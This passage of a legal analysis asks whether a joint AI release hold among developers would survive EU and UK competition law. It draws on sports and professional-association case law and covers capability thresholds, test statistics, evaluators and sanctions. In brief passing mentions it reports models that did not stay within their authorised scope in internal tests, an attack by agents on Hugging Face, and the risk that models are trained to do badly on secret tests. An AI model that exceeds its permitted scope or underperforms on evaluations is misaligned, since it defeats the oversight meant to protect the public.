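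The forum should record why it rejected measures milder than the one it chose, and those reasons should be about safety, because a claimant will search the minutes for remarks about members' own interests. In *API*, the Commission pointed to the minutes of a meeting at which the Osservatorio's members had disagreed about the minimum costs. One member had objected because of the interests of the association he represented. The Court mentioned this when it explained why it did not regard the body as working in the public interest.

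### Pausing alone

The least restrictive alternative is for each developer to restrain itself, and the events of 2026 suggest that companies sometimes do.

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

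The shelved release is the most damaging example for Rule B because a developer found a safety problem and kept the model from customers without needing its rivals' agreement. A claimant could fairly ask what a joint hold would have added.

The other pauses are weaker evidence. They were short responses to incidents, and each company decided for itself what to pause and when to resume. They mostly affected training and testing, so they give little indication of whether a developer would hold back a finished product while a rival took its customers. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after ending its hold on the large training run. It was also already able to sell that model when it shelved GPT-6.1, so it had less to lose by waiting than a company with nothing comparable on the market.

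The developers' best evidence on the other side is a change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company promises to adopt as its models improve. The policy had included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped it. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 similarly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions that included a public acknowledgement.

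Both texts predate the proposals of September 2026, so nobody wrote them to defend a joint rule. They also describe the problem that a joint rule would address, which is that a developer's caution depends on what its rivals do. However, they are statements of policy and do not prove how the companies behave. Anthropic, for example, paused some work in the summer even though its policy had become more permissive. The developers would have a much stronger case with internal records showing that a company shortened its tests or released a model early because a competitor was about to launch.

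A claimant could also argue that Anthropic can simply restore its pledge, and that a company should not be able to make a cartel necessary by refusing to behave well on its own. This argument has force, but it would also defeat the collective rules the Court accepted in *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina*, since each Dutch lawyer could have declined to form a partnership with an accountant and each athlete could have refused to take drugs. If individual restraint always counted as an equally effective alternative, no professional or sporting rule could be necessary. A court should ask what companies will probably do under competitive pressure, and the written reservations are relevant to that question.

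Whether unilateral restraint would work as well as a joint hold also depends on the danger. It would work as well against misuse only if every developer with a comparable model adopted it and kept to it. But each developer can remove its own part of the risk of autonomous harm without anyone's help. The case for acting jointly is therefore stronger for misuse, although the evidence that the danger exists is stronger for autonomous cyberattacks.

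### Leaving it to public law

*API* gives opponents of a joint rule their strongest argument. The Court rejected minimum haulage prices partly because public rules already dealt with road safety, and the EU now has public rules on the dangers of advanced AI.

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act defines partly by the computing power used in training. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also protect the models against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises them. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

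The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and they promise not to go ahead with a model whose risk exceeds it. They must also normally have independent external evaluators assess the model. A signatory has therefore already accepted something quite like a release hold, except that the signatory itself decides whether the risk is too high.

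Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand documents, test a model directly or through experts, and require a provider to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model's availability or have the provider withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

On this view, a joint rule is unnecessary because the law already requires safe models and a public authority can punish providers of unsafe ones. The argument is also attractive because the Commission answers to elected institutions and does not sell models. *API* suggests that if providers neglect their duties, the remedy is rigorous enforcement.

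To reply, the developers have to point to gaps in the law and show that their rule fills them. Four gaps are worth examining.

The most important gap is that the Act does not generally require approval before release. A signatory of the Code gives the AI Office its report on a model by the time the model goes on sale, which leaves the Office little opportunity to check the safeguards first. The Commission can intervene afterwards, but an attacker may already have used the model. If the developer has published the model's parameters, withdrawing the model does not remove existing copies. Rule B fills this gap by requiring verification before release. The gap also distinguishes AI from haulage, where the working-time and roadworthiness rules applied before an accident happened.

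The Code also lets each provider set its own level of acceptable risk, so two companies can comply fully and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. A joint rule could set a common level. The claimant's best response is that the Commission can object to a level that is too lax. The developers would then need to show that differences between providers leave the public exposed, since inconsistency alone is not a danger.

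Whether the Act covers internal use is less clear. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, yet Article 55 also mentions risks that stem from development. The Commission may be able to supervise the training of a model that its provider later sells, but it would find this much harder with a model that never leaves the company. A release hold alone does not address this gap in supervision, so developers can cite the gap to justify a hold only if they also add the isolation and monitoring conditions that the agents' attack on Hugging Face made advisable.

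The last gap is geographical, because the Act applies to models on the EU market and a developer could release a model elsewhere first. Someone could then use it to attack a European hospital from abroad. Rule B covers this gap if members promise to hold a model back worldwide, but a promise limited to Europe would add nothing here.

Some other gaps are weak grounds for joint rules. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but this affects few of today's most capable models. Meta refused to sign the Code when it came out, but Article 55 binds it anyway, and a voluntary forum could not force it to join either.

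A claimant who accepts that the gaps exist could still propose a less restrictive way to close them. The developers could ask the AI Office to put a common threshold and prior verification into the Code. That process would be open to companies outside the forum, and a public authority would supervise it. This alternative is probably the strongest challenge to the necessity of Rule B, because it offers the same protection with less risk that the leading companies write the rule in their own favour.

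Revising the Code could take too long. Drafting the first Code took from September 2024 to July 2025, and a revision that introduced prior verification would be controversial. Open-weight models lag the frontier by only about four months, so the capability that worries the members could be freely available before a revised Code appeared. A future revision is therefore not as effective as an immediate joint hold during the months when the public needs protection. This reasoning supports a temporary hold, provided that the members propose the change to the AI Office at the same time and end their own arrangement if the change is adopted. A forum that had opposed public rules could not rely on their absence to justify a hold.

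## Setting the threshold and the procedure around it

Even if competing developers need a joint release hold, it can restrict competition too much if its capability threshold is so low that it keeps harmless models off the market. A threshold that is too high lets dangerous models through. The developers also need someone to apply the threshold, and whoever does so gains the power to stop a competitor's product. EU courts have dealt with both problems, mostly in cases about sport.

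### The nandrolone limit in *Meca-Medina*

The closest precedent for a numerical safety limit is the CJEU's judgment in *David Meca-Medina and Igor Majcen v Commission of the European Communities* (2006). Meca-Medina and Majcen, both professional long-distance swimmers, tested positive for nandrolone, an anabolic steroid, at a World Cup race in January 1999. Because the human body can produce small amounts of nandrolone, the sporting bodies treated it as doping in men only above 2 nanograms per millilitre of urine. Meca-Medina had 9.7 and Majcen 3.9, and the international swimming federation suspended both for four years.

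In January 2000, experiments showed that people who eat certain foods, such as boar meat, can exceed the limit without taking any drug. The Court of Arbitration for Sport reconsidered the case and cut the suspensions to two years. The swimmers then complained to the Commission that the limit had no safe scientific basis and could exclude innocent athletes. The Commission rejected their complaint, and they took the case to the EU courts.

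The Court accepted that penalties are inherent in a doping ban because the ban has to be enforced, but it noted that an unjustified penalty wrongly shuts an athlete out of competition. At paragraph 48 it therefore said that such rules can be excessive in two ways, by drawing the line between doping and innocence in the wrong place or by punishing too severely. A release hold can be excessive in the same two ways.

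The Court upheld the limit after considering whether it was so low that it did not take enough account of natural production. It judged this by the scientific knowledge available when the sporting bodies adopted the rules, or at the latest when they punished the swimmers in 1999. All studies published by then had found average natural production 20 times below the limit, or about 0.1 nanograms. The highest natural value on record was nearly a third below the limit. The swimmers said that an expert had reported the boar-meat problem as early as 1993, but they had not shown that most scientists had confirmed it by 1999.

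### Whether the swimmers would lose today

The swimmers lost partly because they were challenging the Commission's refusal to act on a complaint, so they had to show that the Commission had made a manifest error. They also did not say what the correct limit would have been, and the Court held this against them. They did not argue that the penalties were excessive, so the Court did not examine the suspensions.

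These weaknesses would matter much less now that the party relying on the exception must prove that it applies. A claimant would not have to suggest a better number, and the sporting bodies would have to justify a starting penalty of four years for a first offence. The limit would probably survive, because published studies supported it and it was set with a margin above the highest natural value. The penalty would be harder to defend, because the rules presumed guilt from the test result and left athletes to prove they were innocent or had not been careless.

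In 2006 the Court disregarded studies that appeared after the Commission's decision, because it was reviewing whether that decision had been lawful. A national court judging an AI threshold would probably consider newer studies too, as in *Scotch Whisky*. If the forum kept its threshold after experiments had shown that a model could exceed it for a harmless reason, as an athlete could by eating boar meat, it would have difficulty defending the next hold.

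AI developers also lack the kind of evidence that supported the nandrolone limit, because there is no agreed record of how harmless models score on dangerous tasks. The forum could build one by running its test on models that are already available, including those that anyone can download, and on people using ordinary tools. If the threshold is 50% and several models that have been available for a year score 55%, either the threshold is too low or those models are dangerous too, in which case the members should explain why no known attack has involved them. This comparison would give the threshold some basis in evidence, although the absence of a known attack does not prove that a model is harmless.

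### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

A compute threshold is the easiest kind to write down. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. In the notification, it may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and can amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

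Compute is attractive because a developer can calculate it in advance and an auditor can check it against records. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters (the values a model learns) by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from) and by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the AI Act's threshold.

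But compute is a poor measure of what a particular model can do. In December 2024, a few months after that release, Meta released Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on a similar amount of text. The same formula gives about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, so a hold based on compute would have stopped only the larger model, even though Meta said that the smaller one performed about as well.

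The AI Act's compute threshold would therefore be weak support for a joint hold, even though a legislature chose it. In the Act, it only triggers the duties in Article 55, and providers can keep selling while they carry them out. A claimant could also point out that California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations.

A capability threshold is more closely tied to the harm, because it concerns what the model can do on its own or for an attacker. It can cover a small model with dangerous abilities and leave out a large one without them. But someone has to measure the capability, and the result depends on the test. A model given better tools or more time will often score higher. Developers may also have an incentive to test less thoroughly, because a low score lets them release the model.

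The two thresholds work best in sequence, with compute determining which models need a test and the test result determining which models must wait. An overly broad compute threshold does limited harm if its only consequence is a test, and developers of small models would normally avoid the cost of testing. The evaluator should be able to require a test of a smaller model if there is a specific reason for concern, much as the Commission can designate one. This sequence cannot be used for Rule C, the joint limit on the size of training runs, because the compute limit is itself the restriction.

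### What ten test runs can show

The UK's AISI uses a cyber range, a simulated company network, on which a full attack takes 32 steps. One model completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a later checkpoint, or saved version, did so in 6 of 10. Suppose Rule B started a hold whenever a model could complete the attack at least half the time. Ten runs are too few to tell whether either version meets that threshold, even though the first scored below it and the second above it.

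The same model will succeed in some runs and fail in others, so its score in ten runs may differ considerably from its true success rate, the share it would complete over a very large number of runs. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. For small samples, statisticians often use the Wilson interval. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* runs, the limits of the 95% interval are:

[*p* + z²/2n ± z√(*p*(1 − *p*)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

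For 3 successes in 10, the interval is about 11% to 60%, and for 6 in 10 it is about 31% to 83%. Both intervals include 50%, so neither result reliably shows whether a model is above or below that threshold. The results also do not establish that the later checkpoint is better. If both versions had the same true success rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples.

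More runs would help, as the table shows for models that keep succeeding 30% and 60% of the time.

| Number of runs | Interval if 30% succeed | Interval if 60% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% to 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 40 | 18% to 45% | 45% to 74% |
| 100 | 22% to 40% | 50.2% to 69% |

Forty runs would be enough to place the first model below the threshold. The second model is closer to the threshold and needs about a hundred. The forum should therefore choose the number of runs before it sees any results, based on the smallest distance from the threshold that it needs to detect.

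The members could instead keep ten runs and add a safety margin, for example by holding any model unless its whole interval is below 50%. A model would then have to fail at least nine of the ten runs to be released. A model with a true success rate of 30%, well below the threshold, would have about an 85% chance of being held. This is the problem the swimmers raised, that the rule would not take enough account of innocent results. With a hundred runs and the same margin, the chance of wrongly holding that model falls to about 1%. A court would probably ask why the forum had kept a competitor's product off the market when it could have run the test ninety more times.

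A margin in the developer's favour has the opposite problem. If the hold applied only when the whole interval was above 50%, a model could complete eight attacks out of ten and still go on sale. Anything from two to eight successes in ten gives an interval that includes 50%, so in most cases the choice of margin, rather than the test result, would decide whether the hold applied.

A right to a retest seems fair but can defeat the rule. Suppose the hold applies at five or more successes in ten runs, and a model's true success rate is 60%. The model has about a 17% chance of scoring four or fewer and avoiding the hold. If the developer can take the ten-run test up to five times and keep the lowest score, that chance rises to about 60%. The rule should therefore count every run and specify in advance when a retest is available.

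One workable version would start with a hundred runs. A model with 40 or fewer successes could go on sale, and one with 60 or more would have to wait. For results in between, the evaluator would run another hundred and judge all two hundred together, correcting statistically for having looked at the data twice. If the result were still unclear, the hold should apply, because the model would be completing the attack at roughly the rate the members considered dangerous. The extra testing costs money and delays release, but only for models near the threshold.

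Even with good statistics, the forum has to base the threshold on a written account of how a real attack would happen. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has about an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts. A 50% threshold is therefore too high if an attacker can retry unnoticed, though it may be reasonable if the first failure alerts the defenders.

The intervals also measure only the uncertainty due to chance. They do not show whether the simulated network resembles a hospital's, or whether the evaluator gave the model enough time and good enough tools, and more runs would not settle either question. The evaluator should therefore use more than one type of task and give every member's model the same tools, time and computing budget. The rule should set the threshold in terms of the model's true success rate, which the score only estimates. Otherwise members will argue about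 whether 59 successes out of 100 differ from 60.

### Rules made by a competitor

A sound threshold can still distort competition if the people who apply it have an interest in the result. In *OTOC* (2013), the Portuguese order of chartered accountants required its members to take training and also sold training. Lexgo's *ECJ ruling on a system of compulsory training* (2013) reports that accountants needed 35 credits, 12 of which they could earn only from the order's own courses. Other providers could compete for the rest, but they needed the order's approval.

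According to the CJEU's *EU law precludes a professional association from imposing on its members* (2013), the system partly eliminated competition and discriminated against the order's rivals. The approval criteria were vague, and other providers had to apply at least three months before a course began, so they could not respond quickly to new training needs. The order's own courses did not need approval. The Court recognised that training could improve the quality of accountants' work, but thought that clear and reviewable criteria, applied equally to all providers, would have achieved this with less harm to competition. Competition Bulletin (2013) notes that the Court followed the *Wouters* approach without reservation and still found the justification insufficient.

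An AI forum would repeat the mistake if it made members buy tests from an evaluator the forum owned. It might have good reasons, such as keeping dangerous test material secret, but it would also take business away from other evaluators. The forum should publish the qualifications an evaluator needs, including security requirements, and accept anyone who meets them. If only one organisation can run a particular test safely, the forum should record why and regularly check whether that is still true. No member should own or control an evaluator that tests its rivals.

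The CJEU's *European Superleague Company* (2023) involved a stronger conflict of interest. FIFA and its European counterpart, UEFA, organise competitions and earn money from them. Their rules also required prior approval for any new club competition. When leading clubs announced a breakaway league in 2021, the two bodies threatened to exclude clubs and players who took part. The company behind the league sued in Madrid.

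The CJEU accepted that football could have a system of prior approval, but not one that left FIFA and UEFA free to decide as they liked. In its formal ruling, the Court required substantive criteria and detailed procedural rules for both the approval power and the sanctions. Writing for EU Law Analysis (2024), Steve Weatherill describes the required criteria as "transparent, clear and precise" and lists more than a dozen paragraphs in which the Court repeats this kind of requirement. The criteria must prevent arbitrary decisions and discrimination, and be specific enough for a court to review how the association has applied them.

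Because the approval rules lacked such a framework, the Court treated them as a restriction by object. Latham & Watkins draws the same warning from the recent cases. A release hold with vague criteria could therefore fail before anyone considered the danger it was meant to prevent.

Rule B binds only developers that have joined, but a member whose model is on hold still depends on a body that its competitors helped to create. If those competitors could vote on the model's release, they would have the same kind of conflict of interest as UEFA. The members should agree on the threshold but take no part in deciding whether a particular model has reached it.

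Publishing the full test is difficult because developers could train their models to do badly on it. The forum can publish the type of task, the scoring method, the number of runs and the threshold, and keep the exact simulated network secret. A developer then knows what its model must not be able to do, but doesn't see the exact test in advance. After a decision, the evaluator can show the developer its own model's results in confidence.

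*International Skating Union v European Commission* (CJEU, 2023) shows that sanctions can make an approval system worse, and that grading them, as a cautious drafter would, does not help much if they are still too severe. The International Skating Union (ISU) is the world federation for figure skating and speed skating. It required other organisers to get its approval for their events and could ban skaters who took part in unapproved ones. Two Dutch speed skaters complained to the Commission about the threat of a lifetime ban. The ISU later introduced a scale of penalties, but these could still reach ten years or even a lifetime, and the Commission found an infringement. The CJEU upheld that finding on the approval rules.

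### Sanctions and hearings in *CONI*

A hold and a punishment need different safeguards. A developer whose model goes on hold has done nothing wrong, just as an organiser applying to UEFA has broken no rule, but the forum will want to punish a developer that breaks its promise by releasing a held model. The best guide to punishment is *CONI*, the free-movement case about two former Juventus directors. The CJEU (2026) refused to answer questions on competition law in that case because the national court had not explained why it was asking them, but the ruling draws on *Superleague* for much of its reasoning.

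Italian football's disciplinary bodies twice cleared the directors in 2022 of taking part in a scheme that created more than €60 million of fictitious gains. The football prosecutor reopened the case after receiving documents from a criminal investigation, and the football appeal body banned the directors in January 2023. FIFA extended the bans worldwide.

The Court said that sanctions were in themselves a suitable means of enforcing the rules. But the criteria for choosing a sanction must be transparent, objective and non-discriminatory, and they must take account of the nature, duration and seriousness of the breach. The disciplinary body also needs some discretion, and a national court must be able to review how the body uses it. For Rule B, this counts against automatic expulsion for any breach, because it would punish a developer that sent its test records two days late as severely as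 one that knowingly released a held model.

The forum's mildest sanction could be a notice requiring the member to correct a minor breach. For a serious breach, it could publish its findings and charge a contractual penalty that reflects the member's size, the length of the breach and whether it was deliberate. Expulsion should be the last resort. An expelled developer no longer has to follow the rule, so expulsion is of little use as a penalty unless customers care about membership. If they do, it could seriously damage the developer's business, so the forum would have to justify it carefully.

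The directors could ask an Italian administrative court for compensation, but that court could not lift their bans. The Court of Justice considered this inadequate unless a proper court had already reviewed the case within the sports system. A court, inside or outside that system, had to be able to examine all the relevant facts and law, annul the sanction and suspend it while the case was pending. One level of court is enough, but the CJEU's *Sports justice* (2026) adds that it must respect the rights of the defence and be independent, in particular of pressure from the sports bodies.

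An AI forum's appeal panel would almost certainly not be a court in this sense, because a court's existence, composition and organisation must be established by law. The forum may still have a panel, which would be quicker than litigation and could have more technical expertise. But the agreement must leave developers free to go to an ordinary court afterwards, and the panel should give written reasons, since a court cannot properly review a decision without them. The developer should be able to see and answer the evidence against its model before the evaluator decides. Its competitors should not be present, because the evidence will include technical secrets.

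Temporary suspension by a court is a harder problem for AI than for football. A judge who suspends a director's ban can later reinstate it, but if a judge suspends a hold and the developer publishes the model's parameters, nobody can get the copies back. The forum might want to exclude such orders and offer compensation instead. The CJEU accepted a restriction of this kind in a 2025 case about radio frequencies, where undoing an allocation could have harmed public-interest goals and innocent third parties. In *CONI* it refused to extend that exception to sporting sanctions, even though Italy warned that lifting the bans could create prolonged uncertainty about the championship table.

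A forum would therefore be unwise to exclude temporary court orders. It can instead ask the judge to consider that release may be irreversible, and propose a narrower order, such as one that lets the developer give a limited number of customers supervised access until the court decides. The radio case suggests that irreversible harm to outsiders carries weight in EU law, but the restriction in that case was in national legislation and its goals came from the EU legislature, whereas a private forum's rules have no such legislative basis.

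### Arbitration and outside review

Developers may prefer arbitration because it is confidential and they can choose arbitrators who understand the technology. The ISU sent disputes to arbitration at the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Switzerland. Swiss courts can review its awards only on narrow grounds and cannot refer questions to the CJEU. The CJEU addressed the need for a court that can do both, reviewing such awards under EU competition law and referring questions to it, at paragraphs 192–198 of the skating judgment.

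In *Royal Football Club Seraing* (2025), the EU Court of Justice held that Belgian courts must be able to check whether a Swiss arbitration award complies with fundamental rules of EU law, including competition law, even though Belgian law treated the award as final. The award had upheld FIFA's punishment of a Belgian club for selling investors a share in its players' future transfer value.

A court might be less suspicious of an arbitration clause in an AI agreement than of one in sport, because a large AI developer can negotiate or stay out of the forum, while athletes and clubs generally have to accept arbitration if they want to compete. But Article 101 TFEU is a rule of public policy, so the members cannot contract out of it. They should choose a place of arbitration within the EU, where a national court can review the award and refer questions to the Court of Justice. Outsiders such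 as customers and rival developers have not agreed to arbitration and can sue in the ordinary courts.

### The Commission's guidelines on standards

A safety threshold is a kind of technical standard, so the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are a useful comparison. Under the guidelines, a standard-setting agreement will normally not restrict competition if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can obtain access to the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The Commission wrote these conditions for matters such as plugs and mobile networks, and the guidelines, like those of 2004, do not bind the Court.

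Rule A, which requires members to have their models tested and publish the results, could use much of this approach, although its members must comply. Rule B departs from it more clearly, since its whole purpose is to prevent members from releasing certain models. Members therefore cannot rely on this safe harbour for Rule B, but the rule could still be lawful if it passes the full legal test.

The same guidelines have a separate safe harbour for sustainability standards. The procedure for setting the standard must be transparent and open to all interested competitors. The standard may bind participants, but they must be free to go further than it requires, and companies that do not take part must be free to ignore it. Participants may exchange only the sensitive information necessary for the standard, and outsiders must have fair access to the result. Finally, either the standard must not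 significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants' combined market share must not exceed 20%.

Rule B could satisfy most of these conditions. The last would be difficult to meet, because the leading developers together probably have well over 20% of the market and a delayed release may leave customers with a worse product for a time. It is also doubtful that preventing an AI catastrophe counts as sustainability under the guidelines, which mainly concern environmental and social aims. The conditions are still a sensible model for a drafter, because they show what the Commission expects when competitors adopt a binding standard for the public good.

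An open forum can be slow, and the danger may be urgent. The guidelines on ordinary standards allow a smaller group to work quickly when necessary, provided that the limit on participation is temporary and all competitors can take part at the major milestones. A few developers could therefore draft the first version of a threshold and then publish it for comments from smaller developers, customers and independent scientists. They should seek these comments before the threshold takes effect, while it is still easy to change.

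None of these cases or guidelines requires a safety rule to have an expiry date, but *Meca-Medina* provides a good reason for one. The nandrolone limit was lawful on the science of 1999, and the boar-meat experiments appeared within a year. Evidence about AI can become outdated even faster. If a threshold has an expiry date, the members have to review current evidence to renew it. If it is permanent, a smaller developer would have to persuade its larger rivals to reconsider it.

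The expiry date should apply to the threshold and not to individual holds, because a developer could just wait for a hold to expire. But the evaluator should have a deadline for its decision, because a slow evaluator could do as much commercial damage as a strict one. If it misses the deadline, a second approved evaluator should take over. Automatic release would be simpler, but it would let a developer benefit from delay, including delay it caused.

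### Checklist for a release hold

The periods below are suggestions, since no court has set any. The last column gives the closest authority for each, though none of these authorities concerns a private AI agreement.

| Clause | What the drafter should write | Closest authority |
|---|---|---|
| When testing starts | Above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or below it if the evaluator gives written reasons | AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 |
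| When a hold starts | A named capability, a success rate, and the harmless baseline from which the members derived it | *Meca-Medina* |
| How to measure | The number of runs, tools, time and computing budget, identical for all members and fixed before testing | *Meca-Medina*; *Superleague* |
| Unclear results | One further series of runs, with every run counted | *Meca-Medina* |
| Who decides | An approved evaluator that no member owns, controls or can dismiss because of a result | *OTOC*; *Superleague* |
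| Other evaluators | Published qualifications, and approval for everyone who meets them | *OTOC* |
| Time limit | A decision within four weeks of receiving the model, after which a second evaluator takes over | *OTOC*, on slow approval |
| Hearing and reasons | Access to the evidence, a chance to reply, and a written decision that competitors see only in summary | *CONI* |
| Breaches | A range of sanctions that reflects seriousness, duration and intent | *ISU*; *CONI* |
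| Courts | Full access to a court that can annul or suspend a decision, with any arbitration based in the EU | *ISU*; *Seraing*; *CONI* |
| New members | Entry on equal terms and a public consultation before each change | Commission guidelines of 2023 |
| Expiry | The threshold lapses after six months unless the members renew it on current evidence | *Meca-Medina*, by extension |

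## Weighing the loss of competition against the risk

A joint safety rule can be the least restrictive measure that works and still restrict competition too much. The last limb of the test, proportionality in the strict sense, addresses this problem. In *ROGON*, the Court of Justice of the European Union asked whether the effects on competition are disproportionate to the public interest in attaining the objective, "in particular by eliminating all competition".

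That is the only fixed limit the Court has set. Its wording makes no exception for very important objectives, so a rule that ended all competition on a market would probably fail even if it prevented a catastrophe. But a rule doesn't pass just because it leaves some competition, since the words "in particular" present the elimination of all competition as only an example. In *OTOC*, decided under the older formula, the Portuguese accountants' order lost even though it had eliminated only part of the competition in training for accountants.

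The marker applies to each relevant market. In *ROGON* the Court considered the market in which the agents worked, although they did not belong to the federation. A release hold likewise affects at least two markets, one for access to AI models and one for testing them. A forum that appointed a single permanent evaluator could eliminate all competition in testing while barely affecting competition between models.

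### What to measure

A court first has to decide which products compete with each other. Competition authorities often ask whether customers would switch to another product if the price rose by 5% to 10%. If customers can do most of the same work with last year's model, the old and new models belong to one market, and a hold removes only part of the supply. A claimant will say that the new capability has no substitute, and that a hold on every model with that capability therefore leaves customers nothing to buy. The members' own advertising could support the claimant, because developers usually stress how a new model differs from the old one.

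| What to measure | Useful evidence | What counts heavily against the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Forms of rivalry that stop | Past competition on capability, release date, price and quality | Members stop competing in several of these ways at once |
| Share of the market covered | Members' sales and usage on each market | Customers have no comparable supplier outside the rule |
| Duration | The length of each hold and the dates of reviews | The restriction outlasts the danger |
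| Rivalry that remains | Price cuts, new features and customers switching during a hold | Members' prices and market shares stop moving |

The loss of competition is the difference between what happens under the rule and what would have happened without it. If a developer would have tested its model for four weeks anyway and the hold lasts six, customers get the model two weeks later because of the rule. This argument is risky for developers, because a claimant can use it to argue that they would have behaved safely on their own.

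Average delays can also hide a distortion of competition. Suppose one developer finishes its model twelve weeks before a rival finishes a comparable one. If evaluation takes six weeks for each model, the first developer keeps its lead. But if it takes fourteen weeks for the first model and one week for the second, the rival releases first. The forum should therefore record how much waiting times differ between members, as well as how long they are.

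Wider market coverage helps developers at one stage of the test and hurts them at another. A hold against misuse works better if it binds every developer with a dangerous model, but it then leaves customers fewer alternatives. A court should not reject a rule just because its coverage is wide, since only rules too narrow to work would then be allowed. But the wider the coverage, the more rivalry the developers will need to show in other respects, such as price, and the shorter the restriction will need to be.

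### Three rulings on one fee cap

FIFA's cap on football agents' fees shows how capable judges can assess the same restriction differently. For an agent who represents only the player, the cap is 5% of the first $200,000 of the player's annual pay and 3% of the rest. Such an agent can charge up to $34,000 a year for a client who earns $1 million a year.

The Court of Arbitration for Sport accepted FIFA's cap in July 2023 as a justified restriction of competition by effect. It allowed FIFA "a certain margin of appreciation" and expected the challenger to show a manifest error. Four months later, an English tribunal said the court was wrong to expect this, because the manifest error standard in *Meca-Medina* had protected the Commission, not the sporting bodies.

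Four agencies brought the English case, *CAA Base Limited v The Football Association Limited* (2023), to arbitration under the Football Association's Rule K, before two former UK Supreme Court judges and a former judge of the Court of Justice. The tribunal ruled that the exception did not cover the cap, because FIFA was regulating prices in a "purely economic context" and nobody had suggested that football matches were unfair without the cap. In case that was wrong, the tribunal also considered whether the cap was reasonably necessary, and could find no justifiable connection between it and the abuses FIFA described.

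FIFA mainly argued that agents have a conflict of interest, because an agent might steer a player towards the club that pays the agent more, even if another club would pay the player more. In its view, linking the agent's fee to the player's pay would align their interests. The agents replied that players sometimes accept lower pay to play more often, and that a fee linked to pay gives the agent a reason to discourage them from making that choice. They added that an agent who earns less per transfer may try to arrange more transfers.

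FIFA's own documents weakened its case. In a 2018 white paper, it contrasted the $446 million that clubs had paid agents in 2017 with the $20 million paid in compensation for training young players. A 2019 presentation included a caricature of an agent with dollar signs above his head. The FA Rule K arbitral tribunal concluded from this history that FIFA had originally wanted to reduce fees it considered excessive, and that the conflict-of-interest rationale appeared later. In an internal memorandum, FIFA had admitted that it lacked evidence "justifying a certain percentage rather than another".

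The Court of Justice was more favourable in *RRC Sports* in July 2026. White & Case explains that the Court did not regard the cap as a restriction by object, because it was not a rigid price ceiling and did not prevent competition on price or quality. Chaparro Yedro adds that the cap rises with the player's salary or the transfer fee, and that an agent who provides a better service can still earn more within it. The Court also considered the cap not obviously disproportionate, provided the court in Mainz finds no milder measure that is equally effective.

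Hengeler Mueller, the law firm that represented FIFA, reports that the cap "can be justified". That is accurate, but the ruling leaves the court in Mainz to decide whether it is justified. Other German courts had also suspended similar cases to await the ruling.

Part of the disagreement is legal. The English tribunal started from the fact that a cap fixes prices, whereas the Court of Justice looked at how much room the cap left for competition. The tribunal also expected a link to fair sport, which the Court did not require. Heermann (2024), writing before *RRC Sports*, examined the German and arbitral rulings and concluded that the cap was incompatible with EU competition law, so the disagreement was not simply between English and EU lawyers.

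The rest is about evidence. The English tribunal read FIFA's internal documents and heard its former deputy secretary general cross-examined about them, while the Court of Justice of the European Union was only answering a national court's questions about EU law. The judges in Mainz could accept that a fee cap can in principle reduce conflicts of interest and still reject FIFA's cap after reading documents like those the tribunal saw.

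Neither the tribunal nor the Court of Justice fully weighed harm against benefit. The tribunal had already found no connection between the cap and its aims, and the Court left the matter open. But the agents complained that FIFA had never compared the harm to all players and clubs from a poorer service with the benefit of stopping individual abuses. An AI customer could make the same complaint about a release hold, which delays a model for everyone to stop a few attackers. Developers should prepare that comparison before they adopt the hold, using records that show they had safety in mind from the start.

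### A joint AI rule under UK law

The English tribunal applied the Chapter I prohibition in the Competition Act 1998, which is the UK's counterpart to Article 101(1) TFEU and covers agreements that may affect trade within the UK. Section 9 of the Act provides an exemption similar to the one in Article 101(3). A worldwide release hold would have to satisfy both EU and UK competition law.

Lewis explains in *Football Agents Regulations* that the tribunal treated the football rules as an agreement between the clubs as well as a decision by their association, because a club that joins a league agrees to follow its rules. Chapter I could therefore apply to an AI forum's rules even if the developers never sign a separate contract with each other.

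Section 60A of the Act requires UK courts to avoid inconsistency with EU principles and rulings from before the end of 2020, unless one of several listed reasons justifies a departure. This includes *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina*. The rulings of December 2023 and July 2026 came later, so UK courts may consider them but need not follow them.

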